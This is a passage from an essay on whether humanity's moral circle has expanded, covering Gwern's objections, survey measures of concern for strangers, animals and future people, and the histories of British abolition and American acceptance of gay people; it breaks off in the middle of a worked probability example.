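Gwern's case is stronger for beings whose standing has changed back and forth. The Twelve Tables, Rome's first written laws, required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn at once. Greeks abandoned unwanted infants to die, although historians disagree about how many. One estimates that up to 20 per cent of Athenian girls were killed, while another argues that a rate of 10 per cent or more is demographically impossible. Imperial Rome seems to have eventually banned infanticide, but Tertullian, a Christian writing in the middle of the imperial period, claimed that people broke no law with greater impunity. Early Christians condemned infanticide but seem to have permitted abortion. The Catholic Church now opposes abortion as murder, while many countries allow it.

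Gwern says that anyone who regards a fetus as human must think that millions of abortions a year cancel out centuries of moral progress. Anyone who doesn't, he says, has only changed their mind about a fact, as people did when they stopped believing in witches. The second claim is doubtful, because two people can agree about every stage of embryonic development and still disagree about when the developing being begins to count morally. Their dispute is about where the edge of the circle lies, so more biology may not settle it, and calling either answer an expansion takes a side.

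Judicial torture has also come and gone repeatedly. On Gwern's account, some northern European peoples used little of it before Rome conquered them, much more under Roman rule, and little again afterwards. Centralizing states then brought it back when they revived Roman law, and gave it up as they became more liberal. China has been through even more cycles.

A run of changes like this can look like a trend when there is none. Gwern cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that evolution can produce very complex life without favoring complexity. Life can't be simpler than a certain minimum, so some lineages that start near that minimum and change at random will become very complex. The same could be true of moral concern. A circle that starts out containing only a person's family has almost no room to shrink, so random changes would widen it on average for a while, but they would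 give no reason to expect it to stay wide.

### What a circle leaves out

A circle can represent a person's concern only if each being lies at a single distance from that person. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue for including all sentient beings, those that can have good or bad experiences, but they describe actual concern as a "multidimensional gradient". Someone may be close in space, social ties or resemblance but distant in the other respects. A woman may care more about a friend in another country than about the man next door, and more about her dog than about either. The gradient also extends below zero, to beings a person would like to see harmed.

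Anthis and Paez deliberately define expansion in a way that leaves open whether the change was good. Their definition also measures gross rather than net expansion, so a society that lets in one group while throwing out another counts as having expanded its circle. They show why a net measure is hard to construct. If a society stops caring about one group of 1,000 beings and starts caring about two groups of 100 each, its circle has grown by one group but shrunk by 800 individuals.

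The dead, one of Gwern's examples, greatly outnumber the living, so counting each dead person as a lost member of the circle produces an enormous contraction, whatever happened to slaves or foreigners. But Anthis and Paez put the number of insects and other tiny wild animals at more than a quintillion, so if a society began to give insects even a little weight, that gain would far exceed the loss of the dead. The total depends almost entirely on which beings are counted. Many people would think it reasonable to count only beings that can feel, which excludes the gods and the dead. But that restriction is itself a modern moral view, and Gwern objects that it settles the result in advance.

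Even with an agreed list of beings, one number cannot describe a moral circle. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (Ruiz 2026) distinguishes "width", the range of beings included, from "depth", the weight they get. In Ruiz's terms, Singer's view is a "Moral Cylinder", equally deep all the way to the edge, while most people's concern is closer to a "Moral Cone". Ruiz points out that few societies gave women no moral standing at all, so much of the progress women made was an increase in depth.

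Two societies can rank differently on the width and depth of their moral circles. Two imaginary societies, North and South, each have 1,000 citizens and know of 9,000 foreigners and 90,000 animals. The table gives the weight each society places on one individual's interests, relative to 1 for a fellow citizen.

| | Citizen | Foreigner | Animal | Beings included | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
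| North | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| South | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 2,800 |

South's circle is ten times as wide, but North gives almost twice as much concern in total. A foreigner would be much better off dealing with North, while a pig would be slightly better off in South. If North turned into South over a century, a historian who counted the beings in the circle would report a great expansion, even though total concern had fallen by almost half.

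Giving enemies negative weight can change the ranking again. Ruiz notes that people have sometimes given negative weight to plagues of insects or to enemy soldiers, treating their destruction as good. Suppose North goes to war with a country that contains 3,000 of the foreigners, and North now gives each of them a weight of −0.5. North's total falls to 1,000 + 3,000 − 1,500 = 2,500, which is below South's. A measure that didn't allow negative weights would miss half of that drop.

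The figures could also describe either what people believe or what they do. Anthis and Paez distinguish an attitudinal circle, shown by people's stated beliefs, from a behavioural one, shown by their choices. If the people of South say that animals count a little but always buy the cheapest meat, their behavioural circle may be no wider than North's.

Some moral changes neither add anyone to the moral circle nor remove anyone from it. Ruiz's examples include the end of the belief that interracial relationships are immoral, and the recognition that casual sexual harassment is wrong. The circle metaphor also conflates mattering morally with having moral responsibility. Medieval courts put animals on trial, and Gwern treats the acquittal of rats and insects as a kind of protection that animals have since lost. Ruiz counts the end of such trials as progress, because a being can matter morally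 without being capable of deserving blame. He still considers inclusion an important form of moral progress, but only one of several.

### Judging the change by its own results

Even if concern has widened by some sensible measure, the argument from the moral circle also depends on its fourth statement, that the widening is good. The people who call it good are judging it by values they acquired through that same change.

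An ancient Egyptian who had paid to have his father's body preserved would judge moral change by different values than ours. Gwern mentions that people later dug up mummies by the thousand and that some were made into a paint called mummy brown. The Egyptian would hardly agree that his devotion to his father had generalized well, even if he learned that the same civilization had begun to worry about the welfare of hens.

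If history had gone the other way, and people today cared intensely about their ancestors and clans and very little about foreigners, they would approve of that change too. People mostly approve of whatever process gave them their values, so their approval can't show whether the process went well.

New College has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its present fellows can reasonably call it a success, since it has survived for more than six hundred years and Dawkins describes its choristers' music as magical. But it has almost stopped doing the main thing Wykeham founded it to do. People who ask whether an arrangement will hold up in new conditions usually ask on behalf of whoever set it up, and by Wykeham's standard New College has largely failed.

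Nobody designed the social instincts, so they can't be judged by a designer's aims. They can be judged by the aims of the people acting on them only while those people care about the same beings, so this standard gives no way to choose between the Egyptian and a modern vegetarian.

### Three ways to answer the Egyptian

One answer is that when earlier people stated a general principle and broke it, later people can claim to have done better by their predecessors' own standard. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal and kept slaves, and Gwern thinks he surely saw that slavery was on its way out. Myrdal watched Americans struggle with the same kind of inconsistency between principle and practice in the 1940s. Abolition therefore carried out a value Jefferson had already stated rather than imposing a foreign one.

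But some of those standards count against later generations. The Acts of the Apostles describes early Christians who sold their property and shared the money according to need. When a couple named Ananias and Sapphira secretly kept some of the price of a field, both fell down dead. Gwern observes that no Christian society he knows of has made such withholding a crime, even though the story is supposed to record something that really happened. A defender of the expanding circle who cites Jefferson's principle but ignores this one is selecting the evidence that fits. The answer also does little to address the Egyptian's own reasons, which concerned his father and the gods.

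Another answer is that separate societies have moved in the same direction, which suggests they are right, just as two surveyors who independently get the same area for a field are probably both right. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that values have become more liberal over human history and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. If so, the modern standard is not just a local taste, and the Egyptian was mistaken.

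Agreement between societies means little if they copied one another, and modern societies have done so a great deal, as Greenhill's study of governments found. They also share other influences. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Testing Moral Progress* argues that rising wealth explains the variation in values much better than a slow discovery of moral truth. Wealth can affect a whole society in ways that don't show up in comparisons of its richer and poorer members. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even where rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. The post also questions whether opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago, as convergence would imply.

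Gwern also collects ethnographic accounts of peoples in the Amazon, New Guinea and Micronesia who believed they lived among dead ancestors and spirits as well as living neighbours. The ancient Near East had similar beliefs. If agreement between separate traditions is a sign of truth, it supports honouring the dead at least as well as it supports liberal values, because these societies had much less contact with one another than modern states do. Convergence is therefore at most weak evidence that the modern circle is the right one.

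The remaining answer is that people would endorse the wider circle if they knew the facts and thought carefully. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that fully rational people would come to agree about morals, partly because disputes that once seemed hopeless have often ended in agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines this inference, which works only if people came to agree because of good arguments. If they agreed because they copied prestigious neighbours or grew up in safer conditions, their agreement is weak evidence of what careful thought would produce.

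Gwern raises a puzzle about such predictions. If people can foresee that further thought will lead them to give up meat, it is odd that they have not changed their minds already, just as it would be odd to know that a tossed coin will come up tails and not bet on tails. He allows that morality may not work so efficiently, because most people may be set in their views while a few attentive ones see what is coming. People can also accept a conclusion but put off acting on it because it is inconvenient.

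We can't ask the Egyptian to reflect with modern knowledge. The nearest evidence comes from people who have held both a narrower and a wider view and can compare them. People who lose a prejudice rarely seem to want it back, which gives the wider view some support. But people also convert in the other direction, and Gwern suggests that adults who convert to a religion may take its old demands more seriously than people born into it.

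Reflection is most likely to support dropping an earlier concern when that concern depended on a false belief. If the Egyptian became convinced that his father no longer needed his body, he might stop minding that it was made into paint. But he might also say that a son who loved his father would not let anyone grind him up, whatever had become of his soul, and many people alive today would agree.

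## How much concern reaches strangers, animals and future people today

Psychologists and economists have asked tens of thousands of people how much they care about strangers, animals and future people. The answers bear on the second statement in the argument, that human concern now reaches these groups. They are less useful for deciding whether that concern has grown, because researchers designed the main measures within the last twenty years or so and have no earlier results to compare.

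### Thirty beings and four zones

On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published in 2016, respondents sort 30 beings and things into four zones. The inner circle (3 points each) is for those whose welfare the respondent feels personally obliged to ensure. The outer circle (2 points) is for moderate concern with a much weaker sense of obligation, and the fringes (1 point) are for minimal concern with no obligation. Anything outside the boundary scores 0, because concern for it would be "extreme or nonsensical". Total scores run from 0 to 90.

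In *Moral expansiveness short form*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) gave 518 Americans either this scale or a ten-item version. These averages come from the people who took the full scale.

| Group | Examples | Average (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | partner, close friend | 2.90 |
| Own group | co-worker, fellow citizen | 2.06 |
| Revered people | charity worker, soldier | 1.90 |
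| Marginalized people | refugee, mentally disabled person | 1.79 |
| Outsiders | foreign citizen, person of another religion | 1.54 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest | 1.36 |
| More sentient animals | chimpanzee, cow | 1.30 |
| Less sentient animals | chicken, fish | 1.16 |
| Plants | apple tree, rose bush | 1.05 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist | 0.46 |

On average, respondents placed outsiders about halfway between moderate and minimal concern, and animals a little above minimal. So the second statement is true of the range of these people's concern, but "much further" overstates their concern for nonhumans.

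Each group has three members, so the averages add up to about 46.6 out of 90. The figure does not seem peculiar to Americans. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, found an average of 45.9 among 6,665 mostly young people recruited through universities in 36 countries. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in scores. Students from different countries may resemble one another more than the wider populations do, so the true differences between countries could be larger.

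Scores were lower among people who trusted others less, who thought the social fabric was breaking down, or who believed wealth was very unequal in their country. Actual inequality, as the World Bank measures it, made no detectable difference. This fits Buchanan and Powell's suggestion that believing in a danger is enough to narrow people's concern, although people with wide sympathies may also find it easier to trust.

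On average, respondents rated reefs and forests slightly above chimpanzees and cows, and apple trees well above murderers. A reef has no interests to count for their own sake, so some of the points probably reflect a love of beautiful or rare things and not moral concern as defined at the start. The ratings also fit poorly with the view that concern follows signs such as faces and cries, since murderers have faces and voices and trees have neither. Byrnes's account can explain the murderer's low score, because the brain classes him as an enemy, but it doesn't explain why a tree scores more than a point.

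The other difficulty is that respondents give up nothing by answering generously. Anyone can put all 30 entities in the inner circle in a couple of minutes. Crimston and colleagues checked the scale against other answers, including whether people would rather their country had the best hospitals in the world or helped to end slavery abroad. They also described an evil dictator who was about to wipe out a group, such as the population of Africa or the world's chimpanzees, and asked how many deaths it would take before the respondent would die in the group's place. Scores on the full scale had a correlation of 0.31 with preferring to help people abroad and 0.24 with willingness to die. The larger correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation, and both of these comparison questions were also hypothetical.

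### Whether concern is a fixed sum

If people care more about strangers by caring less about family, a wide moral circle is partly a shift in concern rather than an increase. Much of the debate about this is political.

Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, report seven studies of liberals and conservatives. The largest drew on volunteers at the website YourMorals.org, who were mostly liberal. Among some 14,000 of them, conservatism correlated at 0.28 with identifying with one's country and −0.34 with identifying with all humanity. Its correlations with love of family (0.065) and love of friends (−0.065) were tiny, and the researchers advise caution about numbers that small. They also found that conservatives somewhat preferred moving dots that held a fixed shape, which they take as a sign that the difference is not only about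 policy.

In another study, 131 Americans divided 100 "moral units" among 16 categories, which ranged from immediate family to "all things in existence" and included mammals, aliens and rocks. More conservative participants tended to give a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). Participants also clicked on a diagram to mark the extent of their moral circle, and the researchers made separate heatmaps of the clicks for liberals and conservatives.

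In these heatmaps, a click on an outer ring marked how far someone's concern reached, not whom they cared about most. But the heatmaps became a meme, and according to Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used them to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families. The researchers' caption, which describes the heatmaps as showing "highest moral allocation", probably contributed to this misreading.

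Waytz and colleagues point out a flaw in the 100-unit task. Every unit a participant gives to mammals is one she can't give to her mother, so the task forces a trade-off even if she doesn't feel one. So they let another 263 people hand out as many units as they liked, and the totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans, but the correlation between ideology and that share dropped to 0.14, and ideology did not predict the total. The researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives differ in how they distribute moral regard, not in how much they have.

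This experiment doesn't remove the trade-off, because shares of a total always add up to 100 percent. Suppose one woman gives 50 units to people and none to animals, and another gives 50 to each. The second woman's human share is half the first's, even though she gives people the same amount. The finding about totals doesn't help much either, since people who use numbers as different as 10 and 10 to the power of 53 are hardly using the same unit.

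Kyle Fiore Law, a psychologist at the University of Utah, revisited the question with three colleagues, including Liane Young, who had also worked on the 2019 studies. In *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), they analysed ratings on versions of the Moral Expansiveness Scale that let people rate each being separately. The ratings came from a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 3,201 people from earlier online studies and 899 newly recruited participants. Liberals and conservatives both gave their highest ratings to those closest to them, and people who cared more about distant beings did not care less about close ones. An earlier version of the work, *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, reports that concern for close and distant beings rose together.

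When the 899 recruits then had to divide 100 points, the trade-off reappeared. Liberals gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends, but both groups still gave the most to family and friends. Law told Dolan that ideology often explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variance in concern for distant beings, whereas the preference for close others was large and nearly universal.

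The positive link between close and distant concern may partly reflect some people's habit of giving everyone high ratings. Still, each method probably captures something real. A family's money and time are limited, so helping a stranger leaves less for the family, and the 100 points are a fair model of that. But much of what strangers and animals need is not to be harmed, and a man can stop cheating foreigners or kicking dogs without depriving his children of anything. The moral circle can therefore widen quite easily when people only have to refrain from harm, but widening it is harder when they have to help.

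### A thousand dollars for two strangers

Student volunteers and visitors to a website about morality are not typical of the general population. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) uses Gallup interviews with about 64,000 people, conducted between September 2020 and February 2021. The samples were nationally representative and came from 60 countries that hold 85 per cent of the world's population.

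Interviewers asked each person to divide a hypothetical $1,000, scaled to local incomes, between two equally well-off people. In some questions, one recipient was a relative, friend, neighbour or someone of the same religion or ethnicity, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In another, one was a random compatriot and the other was a random person from anywhere in the world. The economists call people universalist to the extent that they split the money equally.

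The average country gave the person from anywhere in the world 37.5 per cent of the money, or $375 against $625 for the compatriot. The economists' model turns such a split into a statement about how much each recipient counts. Say the giver puts weight *a* on the compatriot and *b* on the foreigner, and that each doubling of the money does a recipient the same amount of good. If *x* goes to the compatriot, the giver wants to make

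*a* log *x* + *b* log (1,000 − *x*)

as large as possible. At the best split, moving a dollar either way makes no difference, so *a*/*x* = *b*/(1,000 − *x*), and the money divides in the same ratio as the weights. A split of 625 to 375 means that a compatriot counts for about 1.7 times as much as a foreigner. This is far closer to equal concern than kin selection or reciprocity would lead anyone to expect.

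About 27 per cent of people split the money equally on average, and 6 per cent always gave everything to the closer person. When interviewers asked a random half of the sample to do what was "morally right", the closer person's share fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Most people who favour those close to them evidently don't see it as a lapse from a higher standard, though Singer's argument suggests they should.

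The economists say their test measures the relative weight people give to different recipients, not how altruistic people are overall. Someone who loves all humanity and someone who barely cares about anybody can both split the money equally, because neither gives up any of their own. In 11 per cent of decisions, people gave less to the closer recipient. Many of these answers looked like recording errors or misunderstandings, so the economists reversed the answers of about 7 per cent of respondents. The raw data gave similar results in nearly every analysis.

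People were much less even-handed about policy. Interviewers asked whether the national government should focus on helping the country's own poor rather than the poor elsewhere. On a scale from 1 (strongly favouring the country's own poor) to 4, average answers stayed between about 1.3 and 1.7, even among people who split the $1,000 equally. Cappelen and colleagues also describe an earlier American study in which people who split money more evenly gave more to national and international charities and less to local ones. At least with money, some of the concern for distant people does seem to come at the expense of nearer ones, though the nearer people here were neighbours and not family.

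The comparison of countries fits poorly with several of the theories in earlier sections. Chinese respondents gave the more distant person about 26 per cent and Ethiopians about 46 per cent, and richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inclusive morality is a luxury good. College graduates were more universalist than others in rich Western countries but less so in poorer ones, which is a problem for the view that education widens concern by teaching people to reason. The results fit better with the work of Schulz and colleagues, since countries with tighter kinship networks were less universalist. People who had lived longer under democracy were more universalist.

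Young people were also more universalist than old people in nearly every country, with a gap of 4.7 percentage points between ages 20 and 80. If each generation keeps its attitudes, concern for strangers will slowly rise as older generations die. But people may instead become more partial with age, as German and American children seem to, and we can't tell which is happening from a single survey.

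### The hundredth person on the list

In experiments on *social discounting*, people have to weigh their own money against somebody else's. Participants imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, from a spouse or child at number 1 to a stranger at number 100. They might then choose between $130 for themselves alone and $75 each for themselves and person number 20. Someone who is indifferent between these options would give up $55 so that number 20 could have $75. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, found that the sum people would forgo falls along a curve:

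*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *N* is the person's place on the list, *V* is the sum the participant would give up for someone at no distance, and *k* sets how fast generosity declines. If *V* = 75 and, for illustration, *k* = 0.05, the participant would forgo 75/1.05, or about $71, for the closest person, $50 for the tenth, $37.50 for the twentieth and $12.50 for the hundredth. The curve flattens with distance, so the amount falls more between the first person and the tenth than between the fiftieth and the hundredth.

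Measured values of *k* are about this size. *What Makes You Generous*, a study in China, gives 0.074 for people who grew up in cities and 0.044 for people from the countryside. *Social Discounting under Risk* reports 0.044 for ordinary choices and 0.034 for choices that involved risk. With *V* = 75, these values give between $9 and $17 for the hundredth person. However, these values of *k* come from curves fitted to each group's average choices. The average of the individual values in the Chinese study was much higher, at 0.19 for the city group and 0.11 for the rural group, and a *k* of 0.19 gives less than $4 for the hundredth person.

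Under Hamilton's rule, the hundredth person should get nothing. With *k* at 0.05, a participant gives up a sixth of what the stranger gains, which is more than the eighth that the rule allows for a first cousin, though the comparison is rough because money isn't fitness. The gap between close and distant people is wider here than on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Family and friends score less than twice as high as outsiders on that scale, while here the closest person is worth nearly six times as much as the stranger. People who put a foreigner in the scale's outer circle aren't committing to give her two-thirds of what they would give their sister.

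Kinship mostly affects generosity toward the people closest to us. In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, Chinese and French students divided money with real recipients. The Chinese students gave significantly more to family members, but the two groups treated people outside the family alike at every distance. In this experiment, a different curve fitted better than the hyperbola in each country, so the exact formula matters less than the general shape. How steeply generosity falls with distance also varies between people. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* reports that extraordinary altruists value distant others' welfare more than ordinary people do.

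The list stops at a hundred people, and the formula gives absurd results beyond that. A farmer on another continent might be the millionth closest person to a donor, and the formula predicts that the donor would forgo about a seventh of a cent for her. Yet people do send money to such farmers. Perhaps they stop ranking at some point and treat all strangers much alike, or perhaps a photograph or a good argument moves a particular stranger up the list. If a photograph does this, the instincts are responding to a sign of need, but if an argument does, that supports Singer's view.

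### Hens and dolphins

Respondents to the Moral Expansiveness Scale give animals only a little more than minimal concern, and farms slaughter tens of billions of land animals a year, most of them chickens. The survey suggests that most people are fairly consistent, since they say a chicken matters slightly and treat it that way, although writers often call this hypocrisy. Students in Schwitzgebel's experiment kept buying most of their usual meat after a class on meat ethics.

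The law gives animals about the same place. It has gone furthest where few people benefit from the practice, as with blood sports and Australia's ban on most ape experiments. On farms, a 1999 European Union directive outlawed barren battery cages for hens from 2012 but still allowed larger cages with a nest and perches. Hens' welfare now counted enough to get them better cages, but not enough to outweigh the higher egg prices that a ban on all cages would bring.

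Animals are therefore the clearest case of concern that reaches widely but is very weak. Social instincts may be part of the reason, since most people never see or hear the hen, but lack of contact can't explain everything. Most people don't encounter dolphins either, yet a dolphin scored 1.48 on the ten-item version of the scale, compared with 1.28 for a fish. Familiar stories about clever, friendly dolphins could explain the gap, as could the fact that few people want to eat them.

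### People with no faces

Future people are missing from most of these measures. None of the 30 entities on the original Moral Expansiveness Scale is an unborn person. The 16 categories that Waytz and colleagues used include amoebae and alien lifeforms, but the last, "all things in existence", seems to exclude anyone who does not exist yet. The recipients of Gallup's hypothetical $1,000 were all alive. Law and colleagues did add future generations to their new study. As with animals, liberals expressed more concern for them than conservatives did, and neither group put them ahead of family and friends.

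People may discount the unborn heavily. Jones and Rachlin note that similar curves describe how a reward loses value as it becomes more delayed or less certain. Someone born in 2200 is socially distant, far off in time and not certain to exist. If each of these cut the amount a donor would give up for her to a sixth, and the three cuts multiplied, a donor who would give up $75 before any discounting would give up about 35 cents. The cuts may not simply multiply, though, because in *Social Discounting under Risk* generosity fell more slowly with social distance when the choices involved risk.

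Future people are the hardest case for the view that instincts extend unaided. They have no face or cry to set off sympathy, they can't return a favour, and there is no particular individual to picture. Someone born in 2200 also can't approve of anyone alive today, which rules out most of Approval Reward.

On Byrnes's account, future people can arouse sympathy only when someone thinks about them, but the thought alone can be enough. A man who imagines his granddaughter as an old woman in a ruined city could feel real distress. But something has to prompt him to imagine her. His surroundings won't, though a novel, a philosopher or a politician talking about the national debt might.

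A variant of the social discounting experiment could show how much people's concern for future generations depends on picturing their own family. Researchers would replace the hundred acquaintances with people born 25, 50, 100 and 200 years from now. If the concern comes from love of one's own descendants, it should be strong for the grandchildren's generation, drop quickly after that, and be weaker in people who don't expect to have descendants. If it comes from a principle that birth dates don't matter, the amount participants give up should hardly change between 100 and 200 years.

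## What caused two widenings of concern: abolition and the acceptance of gay people

British people turned against slavery over a few generations, and Americans came to accept gay people over a few decades. Both changes were large, and historians or pollsters can date them, so they can help show why people came to care about others they had once ignored or despised. Surveys of how much people care about strangers today can't show that. Human instincts can hardly have changed in either period, so the explanation must lie in something that did change, such as whom people met, what they argued about, or the laws and leaders they lived under.

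The four accounts of moral circle expansion lead to different expectations about such changes.

| Account | When concern widens | Where | Who comes in first | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instincts extend themselves | When people meet the excluded or witness their suffering | Wherever they meet | Relatives, friends and people who look familiar | Rare while contact lasts, unless people come to see the group as enemies |
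| Reasoning extends them | When people have to justify excluding a group | Where public argument is free | Those whose exclusion most plainly contradicts an accepted principle | Rare, since the argument is as good as before |
| Culture and institutions extend them | After changes in law, wealth, safety or prestige | In a few countries, then in those that copy them | Those whose inclusion costs powerful people least | Common when conditions or leaders change |
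| The circle only shifts | At no predictable time | Anywhere | No fixed order | Common, with some groups losing as others gain |

Few writers hold any of these views in so pure a form. Singer, for example, thinks accidents decide when reasoning succeeds, so a change that came at an unexpected time would not refute him. Abolition and the acceptance of gay people also involved more than admitting new beings to the moral circle. A man who thinks gay relationships are sinful may still care whether his gay neighbour is ill, so some of the change was in how much weight people gave to others, or in what they thought others were entitled to do.

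### Abolition in Britain

Some people opposed slavery long before there was a movement against it. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed the historian Christopher Leslie Brown for its podcast, describes signs of antislavery feeling before the seventeenth century and a movement that grew over about 150 years. In the late 1780s, campaigners organized to persuade the British authorities to abolish the slave trade. Parliament ended the trade about twenty years later, in 1807, and passed the law that freed the slaves in 1833 (Lawrence Goldman, lecture for History Reclaimed).

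The long delay before the abolition campaign is hard to explain if sympathy extends on its own, because some people had seen the suffering at close range for generations. John Newton, the clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", had earlier captained a slave ship. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only late in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

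Newton had heard slaves' cries from a few feet away, so few people in Britain can have had more opportunity to feel sympathy for them. Byrnes's account can explain why he felt so little. A crew outnumbered by its captives has reason to see them as enemies, and can also avoid sympathy by thinking of them as cargo. But this explains only how sympathy can fail, not why Newton later condemned the trade. He did so long after he had left the sea, so no longer fearing captives or earning his income from the trade was not enough to change his mind.

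Abolitionists circulated drawings of slave-ship holds that could show a great deal to a shopkeeper who had never been near a slave ship, though nothing new to Newton. The shopkeeper's sympathy may have worked much as Byrnes and Preston would expect, but he felt it because somebody had drawn the picture, printed it and brought it to his town. An account based on instinct can explain why the drawings moved people, but it does not explain why so few people had tried to arouse that sympathy before.

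A more cynical explanation is that Britain gave up the slave trade because it had stopped being profitable, which would leave little widening of concern to explain. Historians have disagreed for generations about whether the trade and the sugar colonies were still making good money in 1807. If they were, economic interest can't easily explain why Parliament acted against them. But even a profitable trade may have enriched only some of the country, so manufacturers with no stake in sugar could support abolition at no cost to themselves. Support from voters who gave up nothing is weak evidence of deep concern, as are the answers of questionnaire respondents who put every animal in their inner circle.

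### Arguments, movements and experiments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives argument much less credit for moral progress than Singer does. She studied the American abolition movement and concluded that traditional philosophical arguments, including the golden rule, did little to overcome biases that racism and inequality had entrenched (Anderson 2015). A slaveholder could agree with the golden rule in church every Sunday as long as he did not think it covered his slaves.

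Her evidence is strongest against the idea that argument converts people who profit from the practice under attack. It is weaker against the idea that argument recruits the people who organize to end the practice, who may be few and have nothing to lose. Most British voters, unlike American planters, lived an ocean away from the plantations and didn't depend on them, so an argument that failed to persuade a planter in Virginia might have persuaded a shopkeeper in Manchester.

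Anderson (2023) begins her own explanation, in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, by asking how anyone can tell that a change in norms was progress "without begging the question in favor of our preferred answer". She proposes judging the process that produced the change. If people changed their norms because they learned or discovered something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She describes two such processes: reducing bias and carrying out "experiments in living", in which people adopt a new arrangement and find out how it works.

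Every society that ended slavery had to experiment with how people would work once nobody owned them. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines what happened in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. A former owner might have thought that freedom required only paying wages, while a former slave might have wanted to choose his employer or farm his own land. Anderson argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of labour did much to shape how others understood freedom. She thinks systematic biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help design and interpret such experiments.

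This is a better answer to the Egyptian than pointing out that modern societies agree with one another, because it does not assume that the modern view is right. It gives a reason to trust the abolition of slavery, since former slaves could say what was wrong with slavery and with the arrangements that replaced it. It works much less well for the outer rings of the moral circle, because a hen can't dispute how a farmer keeps her, and people born in 2200 can't take part in a decision made today. The Egyptian's father can't take part either, so the method can't show whether people were right to stop honouring the dead.

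Anderson's account explains how the movement succeeded better than why it began when it did. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing to politics. He argues that the American Revolution changed what people valued in politics, morals and culture, and that in this new climate a group formed that chose the slave trade as its target. This explains why the movement began in the late 1780s better than a slow growth of sympathy or a gradual improvement in reasoning would, since there is no reason either would have sped up then.

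According to 80,000 Hours, Brown rejects arguments that people were sure to abolish slavery eventually as they became richer and better educated, and he believes the history shows that moral progress is far from inevitable. His view is compatible with Buchanan and Powell's claim that inclusive morality needs safety and wealth, because a society could have both and still not act. It fits less well with Singer's escalator, which is supposed to carry people upward once they begin to reason.

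Historians can't easily establish how far Brown is right, because they can't rerun the eighteenth century without the American Revolution. Comparing countries helps only a little. Once Britain had abolished the slave trade, other governments could imitate it or come under pressure from it, so later abolitions were not independent of Britain's.

### The word "slavery" in two centuries of books

Researchers can follow opinion over longer periods by studying how writers used a word. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place each word near others that appear in similar contexts. They took a separate set of embeddings for each decade from 1800 to the 1990s, trained on English-language books containing about 850 billion words. For each decade, they averaged the positions of a list of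 virtue words and of a list of vice words, then measured how far "slavery" lay from each average.

If *d*₊ is the distance to the virtues and *d*₋ the distance to the vices, the model gives the word a probability of belonging with the vices of

1 / (1 + exp(*d*₋ − *d*₊))

The score is one half when a word is equally far from the virtues and the vices, and about 0.6 when it is 1.0 from the virtues and 0.6 from the vices. To check the method, the researchers removed words from the lists one at a time and had the model classify them. With embeddings from the 1990s, it got about 90 per cent right.

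In the early 1800s the word "slavery" lay on the border between virtue and vice. Over the next two hundred years it moved steadily towards the centre of the vices, apparently faster around the 1860s, at the time of the American Civil War. This change in language continued long after Parliament passed its abolition laws, which suggests that abolition was partly a cause of the moral consensus against slavery, not only a result.

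However, the method can't date the change in Britain, because the record starts in 1800, when the British campaign was already more than ten years old, and the shift in the 1860s suggests that American books strongly influenced the results. The model also reflects the views of people who wrote books, and it can't show whether a writer who placed "slavery" among the vices cared about slaves or only disliked the institution.

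### Americans and gay people

Polls give a much clearer record of the growing acceptance of gay people than exists for abolition. The share of Americans who favoured legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, or about 1.7 points a year. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) also reports that the share calling gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022.

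Many people gave up a view they had held for most of their lives, so acceptance of gay people did not grow only because tolerant young people replaced intolerant old ones. *A psychological account of the unique decline in anti-gay attitudes* (Kumar, Kodipady and Young, 2023) cites Pew Research Center polls from 2001 to 2019. Over that period, support for same-sex marriage rose from 21 to 45 per cent among the Silent Generation, the oldest group polled, from 23 to 44 per cent among Republicans, and from 13 to 29 per cent among white evangelical Protestants.

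Kumar and colleagues think the explanation begins with the fact that being gay is about equally common in every race, religion and political party, so gay people turn up in nearly every family and group of friends. Being gay is also easy to conceal, so a prejudiced father may love his daughter for twenty years before he finds out that she is gay, by which time he already believes she is a good person.

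Some illustrative numbers show how quickly such discoveries could become common. Suppose that 4 per cent of people are gay, spread at random, and that everyone knows fifty people well. If one gay person in ten has told friends and family, the chance that someone knows at least one openly gay person is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18

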